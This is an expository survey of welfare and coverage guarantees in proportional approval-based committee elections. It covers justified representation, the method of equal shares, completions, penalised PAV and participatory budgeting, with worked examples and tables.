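Much of the later work tests whether committees satisfy proportionality axioms, without comparing them with the two maxima. According to *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, one such experiment found that a wide range of rules often satisfy the common axioms. Other researchers have analysed large elections on the Polkadot blockchain and Scottish local elections, where voters rank the candidates.

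*Proportionality in Elections under Feasibility Constraints and Ranked Ballots* (2026) introduces a new proportional rule, the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, and reports experiments closer to the two ratios. On approval ballots, the method of equal shares and sequential PAV had the highest welfare of the proportional rules. A greedy rule built to satisfy PJR+, a weaker property than EJR+, had noticeably lower welfare, and the new rule's was slightly lower still. The proportional rules left similar shares of voters without an approved winner, while the rule that maximises welfare left many more voters without one.

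That share, called the exclusion ratio, also penalizes a rule for voters whom even the best committee would leave out, which the representation ratio does not.

For ranked ballots, the 2026 experiments report results for all elections and, separately, for only those in which the rules elect different committees. Like Lackner and Skowron's filter, the second set focuses on elections where the choice of rule matters, but it does not cap any particular rule's score.

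## The price of requiring justified representation (2021–2022)

The guarantees and the measured averages both describe particular rules. PAV, CC and sequential Phragmén all satisfy JR, but their welfare guarantees differ widely, so the guarantee for any one rule is not enough to tell how much of the loss comes from JR itself. In *The Price of Justified Representation*, Elkind and colleagues asked, independently of any rule, how much welfare or coverage a group must give up if it accepts only committees that satisfy JR.

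### The best committee that an axiom allows

For an axiom X and a committee size k, each price is the largest value that a ratio can take over all elections:

- welfare price of X = highest welfare of any committee ÷ highest welfare of any committee that satisfies X
- coverage price of X = highest coverage of any committee ÷ highest coverage of any committee that satisfies X

A price is at least 1, and a price of 1 means that requiring the axiom causes no loss. Manurangsi and Suksompong, two of the six researchers, had used the same kind of ratio in *The Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods*, which is about dividing objects among people.

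A guarantee is based on the worst committee that a rule may elect, while a price is based on the best committee that the axiom allows. The worst committee would not give a useful price because JR protects only groups of at least n/k voters. Suppose 100 voters fill ten seats, so n/k is ten. Ten candidates have nine different supporters each, with no voter supporting two of them, and ten other candidates have no supporters. No candidate has ten supporters, so every committee satisfies JR, including the one made up of the ten candidates without supporters. That committee has no approvals and the best one has 90, so a price based on the worst committee would be infinite. The same would be true of EJR, which also protects no group in this election.

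If the welfare price of JR is 5, no rule that satisfies JR can have a utilitarian guarantee above 1/5. Conversely, if some rule satisfies JR and has a guarantee of 1/5, the price is at most 5. PAV satisfies JR and has a guarantee of at least 1/(2 + √k), so the price is at most 2 + √k. The party elections that limit all proportional rules, with one large party and many lone voters, show that the price is at least about √k/2. For 100 seats, the price is between 5.3 and 12.

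### The two-stage greedy method

Elkind and colleagues narrowed this range with a method that uses as few seats as it can to satisfy JR and gives the rest to popular candidates.

1. Find the candidate with the most supporters who do not yet have an approved member on the committee. If there are at least n/k such supporters, elect the candidate and repeat this step.
2. When no candidate has that many uncovered supporters, fill the remaining seats with the most approved candidates not yet elected.

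The first stage is sequential CC with an early stop. It elects at most k members, because each one covers at least n/k new voters and there are only n voters. When it stops, no group of n/k uncovered voters approves a common candidate, so the committee satisfies JR. The second stage preserves JR because adding members never leaves a covered voter uncovered.

In the 55-voter election, the quota is about 18.3 voters. The first stage elects c1, who covers 30 voters, and then c4, who covers 20. The best remaining candidate, c7, would cover only 5, so the first stage ends with one seat left. The second stage gives that seat to c2, who has 30 approvals. The result is the compromise committee {c1, c2, c4}, which PAV also elects.

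With 100 voters, 100 seats and a party of ten voters, the first stage fills 91 seats, electing one party candidate and the candidate of each of the 90 lone voters. The party's other candidates fill the remaining nine seats. The committee has 190 approvals, the most possible under JR in this election.

### Why the price is about √k/2

The second stage needs few seats. AV's committee consists of the k most approved candidates, and the top r of them receive at least r/k of the committee's approvals. If the first stage leaves 2√k seats, the method therefore achieves at least 2√k/k, or 2/√k, of the highest welfare, whoever the other members are.

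The first stage may leave fewer seats than that, but only if no candidate is very popular. Suppose the most approved candidate has x quotas of supporters, that is, x·n/k voters. If x is below 1, no group can claim a seat and the method elects AV's committee. Otherwise the first stage elects this candidate first, covering x quotas with one seat. The voters make up k quotas in all, so at most k − x further members can each cover a new quota. The first stage therefore uses at most k − x + 1 seats and leaves at least x − 1.

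Now suppose that all of AV's candidates have x quotas of supporters. (Unequal numbers of approvals only raise the ratio.) The method elects at least x of these candidates, one in the first stage and at least x − 1 in the second. Each of its other members has at least one quota of supporters. Counted in quotas, its committee has at least x·x + (k − x) approvals, while AV's has k·x. The utilitarian ratio is therefore at least

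- x/k + 1/x − 1/k

This is the same formula as for the party elections, with x in place of the party's size s. It is lowest when x is √k, where it equals 2/√k − 1/k. If the top candidate's supporters make up more than √k quotas, the first stage covers a large part of the electorate and leaves more seats for the second stage. If they make up fewer, AV's committee has lower welfare, so less can be lost.

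When √k is a whole number, the party election with s = √k reaches this value exactly, so the price is k/(2√k − 1). For other committee sizes, the two bounds differ slightly. Elkind and colleagues give the price as √k/2, up to a factor that approaches 1 as k grows.

| Seats | √k/2 | Welfare price of JR | Share of the highest welfare that a JR committee can always keep | Limit on the price from PAV's 2020 bound |
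|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 75% | 4 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 2.78 | 36% | 7 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.26 | 19% | 12 |
| 400 | 10 | 10.26 | 9.8% | 22 |

Requiring JR therefore reduces the welfare of a four-member board by at most a quarter, but it could reduce that of a 400-member parliament by nine tenths. The larger loss occurs only with ballots like those in the party elections and a party of a particular size. With 100 seats, the best JR committee achieves 19% of the highest possible welfare if the party has a tenth of the voters, 51% if it has half, and 90% if it has nine tenths.

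The first stage of the method in the proof uses only coverage and the second only approvals, and neither accounts for how many committee members a covered voter already approves. PAV weighs both coverage and approvals at every swap. In the worst case this makes little difference, because the two-stage method achieves the best welfare that JR permits when √k is a whole number.

### Coverage under JR and EJR

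JR has a coverage price of 1 because CC satisfies it, but a JR committee can still cover few voters. In the 25-seat election, 799 voters approve the same 25 candidates, the xs, and 25 groups of 100 voters each approve one candidate of their own. A quota is 132 voters, so none of the small groups can claim a seat. The first stage of the two-stage method elects one x and stops, and the second elects the other 24. This produces AV's committee, which satisfies JR but has a representation ratio of only 0.25.

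Requiring EJR can reduce coverage. Some EJR committee always reaches at least 3/4 of the maximum coverage, and no larger share is guaranteed for all committee sizes, so the coverage price of EJR is 4/3. The limit comes from an election in which half of the voters form a party owed half of the seats.

The proof that 3/4 is always possible starts with an incomplete committee that already satisfies EJR and has not wasted seats. The following procedure produces such a committee.

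1. Find the largest whole number ℓ for which some ℓ·n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates. Elect these candidates and set the ℓ·n/k voters aside.
2. Repeat this with the voters who are left, until no such group exists even for ℓ = 1.

To see that EJR holds, take any group of voters that is owed ℓ members. The procedure cannot end before it sets aside at least one of these voters. Until it sets aside the first, the whole group is available as a choice, so the procedure is working with a number of at least ℓ. That first voter therefore approves at least ℓ members, as EJR requires.

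Suppose this uses a share a of the k seats. The procedure sets aside at least n/k voters for every seat it fills, so the incomplete committee covers at least a share a of all the voters. The remaining seats, a share 1 − a, can go to members of CC's committee. Choosing those who add the most covers at least a share 1 − a of the voters whom CC's committee covers and the incomplete committee does not. Together, the committee reaches at least this share of the maximum coverage:

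- a + (1 − a)²

The lowest value is 3/4, at a = 1/2, when groups with claims hold half of the seats and each of those seats covers no more than its quota. The formula gives 0.91 both when EJR fills a tenth of the seats, because plenty are left for coverage, and when it fills nine tenths, because those seats already cover at least nine tenths of the voters.

The loss is smaller for small committees. In the party election with eight voters and four seats, the party of four is owed two seats. A committee with two seats for the party and two for lone voters covers six voters, while one seat for the party and three for lone voters would cover seven, so the ratio is 0.86. With ten seats the ratio is 0.79.

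The 2021 results left a gap between the bounds on the welfare price of EJR. The price is at most 2 + √k, because PAV satisfies EJR, and at least the price of JR, which is about √k/2. The two-stage method does not narrow this gap, because it ensures only JR. In 2023, Brill and Peters answered an open question from this work with a rule that gives the best utilitarian guarantee possible under proportionality. Suksompong lists the 2022 conference paper as the preliminary version of a journal article published in September 2024, after Brill and Peters's answer.

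### Both totals in one committee

Elkind and colleagues showed that a single JR committee can come close to both the best welfare bound and 3/4 of the maximum coverage. This does not follow from JR having a low price for welfare and a low price for coverage, because different committees could achieve each one.

The construction changes the second stage of the greedy method. About 2√k popular candidates are enough for the welfare bound, so the method needs to reserve only that many seats for them. The other seats left after the first stage can all go to members of CC's committee, as in the proof for EJR. The reserved share shrinks as the committee grows, from 20 seats out of 100 to 200 out of 10,000.

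If the first stage leaves at least 2√k seats, the reserve ensures 2/√k of the highest welfare, and the coverage follows the formula a + (1 − a)², minus a small amount for the reserved seats. If it leaves fewer than 2√k, those seats all go to popular candidates and the earlier argument for welfare applies. The first stage has then filled nearly all the seats and so covered nearly all the voters.

The guaranteed share of the maximum coverage approaches 3/4 as the committee grows. Because the reserved seats may add no coverage, the argument guarantees only 64% for 100 seats and 74% for 10,000. Committees of 10,000 are rare, so the result mainly describes how the two aims behave in the limit.

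In the 25-seat election with 799 voters for the xs, the first stage elects one x, the ten reserved seats go to ten more xs, and the other 14 seats go to the small groups.

| Committee | Seats for the xs | Utilitarian ratio | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage method | 25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage method with ten reserved seats | 11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CC | 1 | 0.16 | 1 |

Because CC's committee is hard to compute, a fast version of the construction fills those seats with sequential CC. Its coverage guarantee is about 63% for large committees.

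### Finding the best JR committee

The price concerns the JR committee with the highest welfare, which the two-stage method does not always find. Elkind and colleagues proved that finding this committee is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, it is also hard to approximate: for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a JR committee whose welfare is within a factor of k^(1/2 − ε) of the best.

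The problem is already hard when there are as many seats as voters. A quota is then one voter, so a JR committee must cover everyone who approves any candidate. Suppose a party of four or more voters approves a long list of candidates, and the other voters approve only candidates with three supporters each. Every seat not needed to cover the other voters can go to a party candidate, who has more approvals. The best JR committee therefore covers the other voters with as few candidates as possible. Finding the smallest such set is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. This example shows only that the exact optimum is hard to find, but the theorem also rules out good approximations.

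Given that limit, the two-stage method does about as well as a fast algorithm can. Its committee has at least 2/√k − 1/k of AV's welfare, and no JR committee can have more welfare than AV's, so the method is always within a factor of about √k/2 of the best JR committee. For very large committees, the theorem leaves almost no room for a fast algorithm to achieve a factor below √k.

The problem becomes easier if the ballots have a simple structure. Elkind and colleagues give an exact algorithm for one-dimensional preferences, such as those in their simulated elections with points on a line. With these preferences, the voters can be ordered so that each candidate's supporters are next to one another. If a candidate outside the committee has all of some member's supporters and more, swapping the two would raise the welfare and keep every covered voter covered, so the best JR committee never leaves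 out such a candidate. Any group with a claim to a seat must therefore lie in a single stretch of uncovered voters between two members, so an algorithm can move along the line and check one stretch at a time.

### Dividing by the best fair committee

The price suggests another way to score a rule: one could divide its welfare by the highest welfare of any committee that satisfies a chosen axiom, instead of by AV's welfare. In the election with 100 seats and a party of ten voters, every proportional rule has a utilitarian ratio of 0.19, but the same 190 approvals give a ratio of 1 when measured against the best JR committee. The new ratio doesn't penalise a rule for welfare that it must lose to satisfy JR.

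Because of the hardness result, this benchmark is harder to compute than AV's welfare, which only requires counting approvals, even in an election with millions of ballots. Finding the best JR committee requires an integer program, which Elkind and colleagues could solve for their experiments with ten seats and 100 candidates, but which may take too long for larger elections. The two-stage method is fast, but it only gives a lower limit for the best JR committee's welfare. AV gives an upper limit, and in a bad election the two are far apart. With 100 seats and the party of ten, the limits are 190 and 1,000. The lower limit is the true value in this case, but the method does not prove that.

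The denominator of the representation ratio is also hard to compute, but sequential CC always achieves at least 63% of it. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed percentage of the best JR committee's score.

The benchmark also depends on which axiom defines fairness. In the election with 135 voters and 12 seats, three parties have 96, 30 and 9 supporters, and a quota is 11.25 voters. JR entitles the two larger parties to one seat each, while EJR entitles them to eight and two.

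| Benchmark | Seats for the three parties | Welfare | PAV's welfare (954) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best committee overall | 12, 0, 0 | 1,152 | 0.83 |
| Best JR committee | 11, 1, 0 | 1,086 | 0.88 |
| Best EJR committee | 10, 2, 0 | 1,020 | 0.94 |

PAV gives the three parties nine, three and zero seats. Its score rises with each stronger axiom because the benchmark falls, but it stays below 1 even against EJR, since PAV gives the middle party three seats and EJR guarantees it only two. The best JR committee has higher welfare than PAV's here and covers the same 126 voters, but it gives the middle party one seat instead of three.

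## Proportional rules that reach the bounds (2022–2026)

The two-stage method keeps as much welfare as JR allows, but it guarantees a group only one seat, however large the group is. In *Completing Priceable Committees* (preprint 2023, AAAI 2024), Brill and Peters showed that a rule satisfying the much stricter EJR+ can do equally well. The rules they studied give seats to groups with a strong enough claim and often stop before the committee is full. The committee's score on both ratios then depends heavily on how the organisers fill the empty seats.

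### The method of equal shares

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the method of equal shares in 2020. Every seat costs one unit of money and every voter starts with k/n units, so the voters together have enough for exactly k seats. The rule repeats these steps:

1. For each unelected candidate, find the price ρ at which the supporters can buy the seat. Each supporter pays ρ, or everything they have left if that is less than ρ.
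2. Elect the candidate with the lowest ρ and deduct the payments.
3. Stop when no unelected candidate's supporters have one unit left between them.

If all s supporters of a candidate can pay in full, the price is 1/s. The rule therefore begins with the most approved candidates, as AV does, and departs from AV once their supporters run short of money.

In the 55-voter election, each voter starts with 3/55 of a unit. The thirty voters have 1.64 units together. They buy c1 for 1/30 each and keep 0.64, which is too little for c2. The twenty voters have 1.09 units and buy c4, while the last five have 0.27 and can buy nothing. Equal shares stops with c1 and c4 elected and one seat empty. Sequential Phragmén fills that seat only because it keeps handing out money. It elects c2 at time 1/15, when each voter has received 0.067 units, compared with 0.055 under equal shares.

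### The greedy justified candidate rule

Brill and Peters built this rule directly from the definition of EJR+. It starts with an empty committee and proceeds as follows:

1. For each unelected candidate and each whole number ℓ from 1 to k, count the supporters who approve fewer than ℓ members so far. They have a claim if there are at least ℓ·n/k of them.
2. Elect the candidate whose supporters form the largest group with a claim.
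3. Stop when no group has a claim.

When the rule stops, no group violates EJR+, and adding more members cannot create a violation. Equal shares also satisfies EJR+.

Both rules elect c1 and c4 in the 55-voter election, but they can differ. In an example by Baychkov, eleven voters fill three seats. Voters 1 to 9 approve c1, voters 1 to 7 approve c2, voters 6 to 9 approve c3, voters 1 to 5 approve c4, and voters 10 and 11 approve c5. Both rules elect c1 first. Under equal shares, c1's nine supporters pay 1/9 each and keep about 0.16, so the seven supporters of c2 still have 1.13 units together and buy a second seat. No remaining candidate's supporters have enough left to buy a third. The greedy rule stops after c1 because the seven supporters of c2 already approve one elected member and would need two quotas, or 7.33 voters, to elect a second.

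### Affordable committees

The greedy rule uses no money, but its choices also correspond to purchases. Brill and Peters call a committee affordable if voters with k/n units each can pay one unit for each member, with each voter paying only for candidates they approve. The committee may have fewer than k members.

Equal shares elects affordable committees by design. The greedy rule does too if each group that wins a seat splits its cost equally. If a voter's last payment comes in a group with a claim to ℓ members, the voter approved fewer than ℓ members before that payment, and so pays at most ℓ times. Winning groups never grow as the rule proceeds, because voters only gain approved members. Every group the voter paid in therefore had at least ℓ·n/k voters, so each payment was at most k/(ℓn) and the total is at most k/n.

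An affordable committee W covers at least a share |W|/k of all voters. The payments add up to |W| units, only covered voters pay, and none pays more than k/n, so at least |W|·n/k voters must pay. In the 55-voter election, c1 and c4 must therefore cover at least 37 voters, and they actually cover 50.

An affordable committee with all k seats filled therefore covers every voter. In many elections no committee of size k can cover every voter, so a rule that elects only affordable committees must sometimes leave seats empty. Sequential Phragmén fills every seat by giving voters more than k/n units when necessary. The coverage argument then fails, and the rule's representation guarantee is only about 1/2.

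### Completing the committee for coverage

A CC completion fills the empty seats with the candidates who together cover the most additional voters. Brill and Peters proved that any affordable committee completed this way reaches at least 3/4 of the maximum coverage.

Elkind and colleagues had proved the same bound for EJR, and their argument works for any affordable committee. If the committee fills a share a of the seats, it covers at least a share a of the voters, so a CC completion again raises its coverage to at least a + (1 − a)² of the maximum, which is never below 3/4. Their procedure had to search for groups of voters who agree on several candidates, but equal shares does not. The result now also holds for EJR+.

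CC's exact optimum is still hard to compute, even for the remaining seats, but sequential CC can fill them quickly. The affordable part W already reaches at least |W|/k of the maximum coverage, which is no less than the share 1 − (1 − 1/k)^|W| that |W| steps of sequential CC guarantee. The final committee therefore has the full guarantee of sequential CC, at least 1 − 1/e. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time rule can guarantee a larger constant share, so requiring EJR+ as well does not lower the best guarantee such rules can achieve.

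The election in which PAV can cover only 50 of a possible 90 voters shows the difference. Fifty voters approve x1 to x5, five groups of ten approve one y each, and there are five seats. Under equal shares, the fifty voters have 2.5 units and buy two xs, while each group of ten has half a unit and buys nothing. A CC completion adds three ys, which covers 80 voters (89% of the maximum) and gives a welfare of 130 approvals out of a possible 250. An AV completion, which fills the empty seats with the most approved remaining candidates, elects the other three xs, which gives all 250 approvals but covers only 50 voters.

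### Completing the committee for welfare

The greedy justified candidate rule with an AV completion has a utilitarian guarantee of 2/√k − 1/k. When √k is a whole number, this equals the upper bound for proportional rules.

In the proof, let d be the most approved candidate outside the completed committee, and let α = s/(n/k), where s is the number of d's supporters and n/k is the quota. If α is below 1, every member has at least as many approvals as d, because the greedy rule elects only candidates with at least n/k supporters and the AV completion adds the most approved remaining candidates. The committee then has the highest possible welfare.

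Now suppose that α is at least 1. Call a member popular if at least s voters approve that member, and let t be the number of popular members. AV's committee can have at most the approvals of these t members plus s for each of the other k − t seats. The completed committee has the same t members, and each of its others has at least n/k approvals. The ratio is lowest when the popular members have exactly s approvals each. In quotas, it is then

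- (tα + k − t)/(kα)

This increases with t, so if t is at least α, the ratio is at least α/k + 1/α − 1/k. This is the formula from the two-stage method, and it never falls below 2/√k − 1/k.

It remains to show that there are at least α popular members. Suppose d's supporters make up 3.5 quotas. While all of them approve fewer than three members, they have a claim, so the rule elects only candidates with groups at least as large as theirs. The rule cannot stop until some supporter of d approves three members, and the first supporter to do so approves three popular members. We still need a fourth. If this voter pays for a fourth member, they do so as part of a group of at least four quotas, so that member is popular too. If the voter pays for three or fewer, at 1/s or less each, they spend at most 3/3.5 of their money. The committee then has an empty seat, and the AV completion fills it with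 somebody who has at least as many approvals as d. The same steps work for any α.

Equal shares gives a slightly lower figure. The supporters of candidate d can elect d by paying 1/s each until one of them has less than 1/s left, and until then the rule elects only candidates with at least s supporters. That supporter started with α/s and has spent more than (α − 1)/s in payments of at most 1/s, so the committee has more than α − 1 popular members. Replacing t with α − 1 in the formula gives at least 2/√k − 2/k.

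| Seats | Greedy rule with AV completion | Equal shares with AV completion | PAV, 2020 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 400 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.045 |

Brill and Peters also extended the combined guarantee of Elkind and colleagues from JR to EJR+. They too reserve about 2√k seats for the most approved candidates, unless the greedy rule fills at least three quarters of the seats. In that case, filling the remaining seats by AV is enough, because the committee already covers three quarters of the voters. The final committee keeps the welfare guarantee of 2/√k − 1/k and reaches at least 3/4 − 2/√k of the maximum coverage, which is 0.55 for 100 seats and 0.73 for 10,000.

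### Why EJR is not enough for welfare

EJR+ and EJR differ only in whether a large group must agree on several candidates, but this leads to very different welfare results. In one example, 280 voters fill eight seats, and eight of the candidates are called the xs. Each voter approves four xs, with four voters for each of the 70 possible combinations. The voters are also split into eight groups of 35, and each group approves one additional candidate of its own, called a y.

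Each x has 140 approvals, so the committee of xs has a welfare of 1,120. The committee of ys has 280 approvals, one from each voter, so its utilitarian ratio is 0.25, but it still satisfies EJR. A group needs 70 voters who agree on two candidates to deserve a second member. Only 60 voters approve any given pair of xs, and at most 35 approve any pair that includes a y. Groups fall even further short of the threshold for three or more members.

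EJR+ rules this committee out because the 140 supporters of x1 make up four quotas, but each approves only one of its members. Equal shares and the greedy rule both elect all eight xs here.

The loss under EJR grows with the number of seats. In Brill and Peters's general construction, each voter approves k^c y-candidates and half of the k x-candidates, where c can be any number between 0 and 1. When k is large, no group of voters big enough to claim more than k^c members agrees on that many candidates. A committee of ys can therefore satisfy EJR while giving each voter only k^c approved members, compared with k/2 from a committee of xs. Its ratio is 2/k^(1 − c), which for small c falls almost as fast as 1/k. The committee of ys is affordable and fills every seat, so no completion can improve it.

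Under EJR+, a popular candidate can go unelected only if its supporters already approve many committee members. If ℓ quotas of voters approve an unelected candidate, at least one of them must approve at least ℓ members. We can set that voter aside and apply the same argument to the rest, though the number of members that one of them must approve falls as the group shrinks. Across the whole group, supporters approve at least (ℓ − 1)/2 members on average.

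Brill and Peters used this average to prove a guarantee of 1/(4√k) − 1/(2k) for every affordable committee that satisfies EJR+ and has an AV completion. They need affordability because EJR+ imposes no constraint when no candidate has a full quota of supporters, so even a committee whose members received no approvals satisfies it.

### Other ways to fill the empty seats

Equal shares can elect nobody, in which case the completion chooses the whole committee. Suppose there are ten seats, 100 voters approve the same ten candidates, and 1,900 voters each approve one candidate of their own. A quota is 200 voters and no candidate has more than 100 supporters, so equal shares elects nobody. An AV completion elects the ten popular candidates, who have 1,000 approvals in total and cover 100 voters. A CC completion elects one popular candidate and nine others, who have 109 approvals in total and cover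 109 voters. The CC completion therefore covers 9% more voters than the AV completion but has 89% less welfare.

One of two other methods from participatory budgeting gives every voter more money until equal shares elects k candidates. In the 55-voter election, giving the voters enough money for four seats elects exactly three candidates, c1, c2 and c4. The Polish city of Wieliczka used a version of this method in a real vote.

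Adding money can also elect too many candidates at once. With ten seats and eleven groups of 20 voters, each group starts with 0.91 units, too little to elect anyone. Once there is enough money for eleven seats, every group buys a candidate, so eleven are elected. The method then returns to the smaller budget, and an AV completion fills all ten seats. If one group approves ten candidates and each other group approves one, the tie-break may give the first group every seat. The committee then covers 20 voters when it could cover 200.

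The other method, completion by perturbation, lets voters help pay for candidates they do not approve. A candidate's supporters spend all their money first, and the seat goes to the candidate who then requires the smallest payments from other voters. In the election with 2,000 voters, the method elects one popular candidate, which uses up the money of all 100 supporters. Candidates approved by a single voter then require slightly smaller payments from other voters, because each has one supporter with money left. They can take all nine remaining seats, although the last one depends on a tie-break. In that case the committee has 109 approvals, the same as with a CC completion.

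| Equal shares completed by | Utilitarian guarantee | Representation guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AV | 2/√k − 2/k | 1/k |
| CC | 1/k | 3/4 |
| More money, then AV | 2/√k − 2/k | 1/k |
| Perturbation | about 1/k | 1/2 |

### A version of PAV that can leave seats empty

PAV always fills k seats, and its committees need not be affordable. In the election with five xs, it can elect all of them, although their fifty supporters have money for only two. In November 2026, Baychkov proposed penalised PAV, which may elect a smaller committee. It maximises

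- PAV score − (n/k) · number of members

and chooses the larger committee in a tie. The idea followed from work on a related rule, for which ChatGPT had proposed a similar penalty in October.

Under penalised PAV, every committee member adds at least n/k to the PAV score, since removing anyone who adds less would improve the result. No unelected candidate would add n/k or more. These two facts imply affordability and EJR+.

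Affordability follows if the supporters of each member share the cost in proportion to what they add to the member's score. A voter who approves u committee members adds 1/u to the score of each. Each member's supporters add at least n/k in total, so the voter pays at most k/(nu) per member, or k/n for all u members.

For EJR+, suppose that ℓ·n/k voters approve an unelected candidate and each of them approves fewer than ℓ committee members. Each voter would add at least 1/ℓ to that candidate's score. Together they would add at least n/k, so the rule would have elected the candidate.

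In Baychkov's eleven-voter election, penalised PAV elects only c1, because adding c2 would raise the score by 3.5 and the penalty is 3.67. When CC fills the remaining seats, penalised PAV guarantees 3/4 of the maximum coverage, while ordinary PAV guarantees only about half. When AV fills them, it guarantees 2/√k − 2/k of the maximum welfare, as equal shares does. Baychkov also gives a polynomial-time version with the same guarantees, which adds and removes candidates one at a time.

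### The same lemma raises PAV's own guarantee

Baychkov's welfare lemma applies to any committee with a threshold λ such that every member adds at least λ to the PAV score and no unelected candidate would add more than λ. For PAV's committee, λ is the smallest amount that any member adds. If an unelected candidate would add more, replacing the member who adds least with that candidate would raise the PAV score, which PAV already maximizes. PAV fills every seat, so the lemma yields the newer bound of 2/√k − 2/k on PAV's utilitarian guarantee.

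To see why, let d be the most approved unelected candidate, let s be the number of d's supporters, and now let α = s/λ. If α is at most 1, every committee member has at least as many supporters as d, so the committee has the highest possible welfare. Otherwise, take the simplest case, in which no member has more supporters than d. The committee's welfare has two parts.

- **First approvals.** Each covered voter has one first approved member. As in the proof that PAV satisfies JR, the amounts that the members add to the score sum to the number of covered voters. Each amount is at least λ, so there are at least kλ covered voters.
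- **Further approvals.** Adding d would raise the score by at most λ. By the inequality between harmonic and arithmetic means, d's supporters approve at least α − 1 members on average. That is at least α − 2 beyond the first, or s(α − 2) approvals in total.

The welfare is therefore at least kλ + s(α − 2). AV's committee has at most ks approvals, which equals kαλ, so the ratio is at least

- 1/α + α/k − 2/k ≥ 2/√k − 2/k

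The 2020 proof separately compared the highest welfare with the covered voters and with the supporters' approvals. Adding the two parts roughly doubles the bound for large committees. If some members have more than d supporters, the further approvals may include approvals of those members. Baychkov's full proof avoids counting these approvals twice.

### Projects with different costs

Participatory budgeting replaces the k seats with a budget b. In *Welfare vs. Representation in Participatory Budgeting*, Fairstein, Meir and colleagues worked out how far both guarantees fall when a voter's utility is the number of funded projects the voter approves. In the table, L is the budget divided by the lowest project cost, h is the highest cost divided by the lowest, and constant factors are left out.

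| Rule | Utilitarian guarantee | Representation guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | between 1/(Lh) and 1/L |
| CC | 1/L | 1 |
| PAV | (ln L)/L | 1/ln L |
| Sequential PAV | between 1/(nL) and 1/n | 1/n |
| Any rule that satisfies EJR and spends the budget | between 1/(nh) and 1/√n | 1/n |

When projects differ in cost, PAV loses its guarantee of order 1/√k because the swap argument fails, as replacing a cheap project with an expensive one may exceed the budget. Suppose the budget covers either one large project or 100 small ones. Six voters approve the large project, and one voter approves all the small ones. The large project has a PAV score of 6, while the small projects together score 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.2. PAV therefore funds the large project, which has 6 approvals, although the small projects have 100 in total.

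Sequential PAV does even worse because it ignores costs at each step. If two voters approve a project that uses the whole budget, and 100 other voters each approve a different project costing a hundredth of the budget, the rule funds the large project first. Its welfare and coverage are then both 2 out of a possible 100.

The guarantees for EJR rules depend on the number of voters. *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares* (Baychkov, Brill and Peters, 2025) shows that if costs can vary freely, these rules cannot guarantee more than 0.1% of the maximum welfare in an election with 1,000 voters. Suppose 999 voters approve a project that costs the entire budget of $100,000, and one voter approves a project that costs $50. That voter's share of the budget is $100, so EJR requires funding the $50 project. The large project then no longer fits, and the welfare is 1 instead of 999.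 A greedy rule that funds projects in order of approvals per dollar makes the same choice.

Measuring utility by the money spent on approved projects does not help. If 999 voters approve a $5 project and one voter approves a $100,000 project, EJR requires funding the $5 project. Welfare is then $4,995 out of a possible $100,000, and it falls further as the small project gets cheaper.

### Cost limits instead of the committee size

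With equal costs, the budget fixes the number of winners at k, which limits how much welfare one small claim can displace. With different costs, the number of winners varies, and a very cheap project can block a very expensive one. Baychkov and colleagues therefore replaced k with the lowest and highest project costs as shares of the budget, c_min/b and c_max/b. The reciprocals of these shares are roughly the largest and smallest numbers of projects that can use up the budget. Organisers can control both shares by setting limits on project costs, but they cannot control how many people vote.

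Equal shares adapts easily to costs. Voters start with b/n dollars each, and the rule buys the project that gives its supporters the most utility for their money. A greedy completion then funds the remaining projects in order of welfare per dollar, as long as they fit. This combination has a utilitarian guarantee of

- 2√(c_min/b) − (c_min + c_max)/b

If all costs are equal, b divided by the cost is k, and the formula becomes 2/√k − 2/k. With a budget of $1 million and costs between $10,000 and $30,000, the general formula gives 0.16, compared with 0.18 for equal costs of $10,000.

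The guarantee holds whether utility is measured by the number of approved projects or the dollars spent on them. It also holds for measures in between, provided that a more expensive project gives a supporter at least as much utility as a cheaper one, but no more utility per dollar. Without these conditions, an EJR rule's welfare ratio can be arbitrarily low even when costs are almost equal.

The proof follows the one for equal costs and repairs a small error in the 2023 argument for equal shares. It compares equal shares with the greedy rule. Both fund the same projects until some supporter of the next one is short of money. After that, equal shares may buy less welfare per dollar, but always at least a minimum amount, because a project's supporters must be able to pay for it. The term c_max/b allows for money that stays unspent because the next project does not fit.

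Baychkov and colleagues also proved that no proportional rule can do much better in general. With a budget of $900,000 and 100 voters, each voter's share is $9,000. Suppose ninety voters each approve a $9,000 project of their own, and the other ten approve enough expensive projects to use the whole budget. EJR requires funding all ninety small projects, as does the weaker form that equal shares satisfies when costs differ. That leaves $90,000 for the other ten voters' projects. The table shows utility in dollars for different costs of the expensive projects.

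| Cost of each expensive project | Left unspent | Utilitarian ratio | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $90,000 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| $9,000 | none | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The coverage argument for affordable committees also works for projects with different costs. If each voter has b/n dollars and pays only for projects they approve, spending a share a of the budget covers at least a share a of the voters. If the rest of the budget then goes to the projects that cover the most new voters, the outcome reaches at least 3/4 − c_max/b of the maximum coverage. The subtracted term again accounts for leftover money that is too little to fund the next project. This bound is consistent with the guarantee of order 1/n in the earlier table, where a single project may cost the whole budget.

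The benchmark is also harder to compute, because finding the highest welfare when costs differ is a knapsack problem, the task of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. The greedy rule always reaches at least 1 − c_max/b of the highest welfare. If it uses the wrong measure of utility, for example by counting projects when voters care about dollars, this guarantee is multiplied by c_min/c_max. With costs between $10,000 and $30,000 and a budget of $1 million, the guarantee falls from 0.97 to 0.32.

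Real votes are much less extreme. Fairstein and colleagues computed both ratios for 130 district votes held in Warsaw between 2017 and 2021.

| Rule | Mean utilitarian ratio | Mean representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no completion | 0.787 | 0.879 |
| Equal shares, perturbation | 0.967 | 0.928 |
| Equal shares, completed by PAV | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| PAV | 0.980 | 0.974 |
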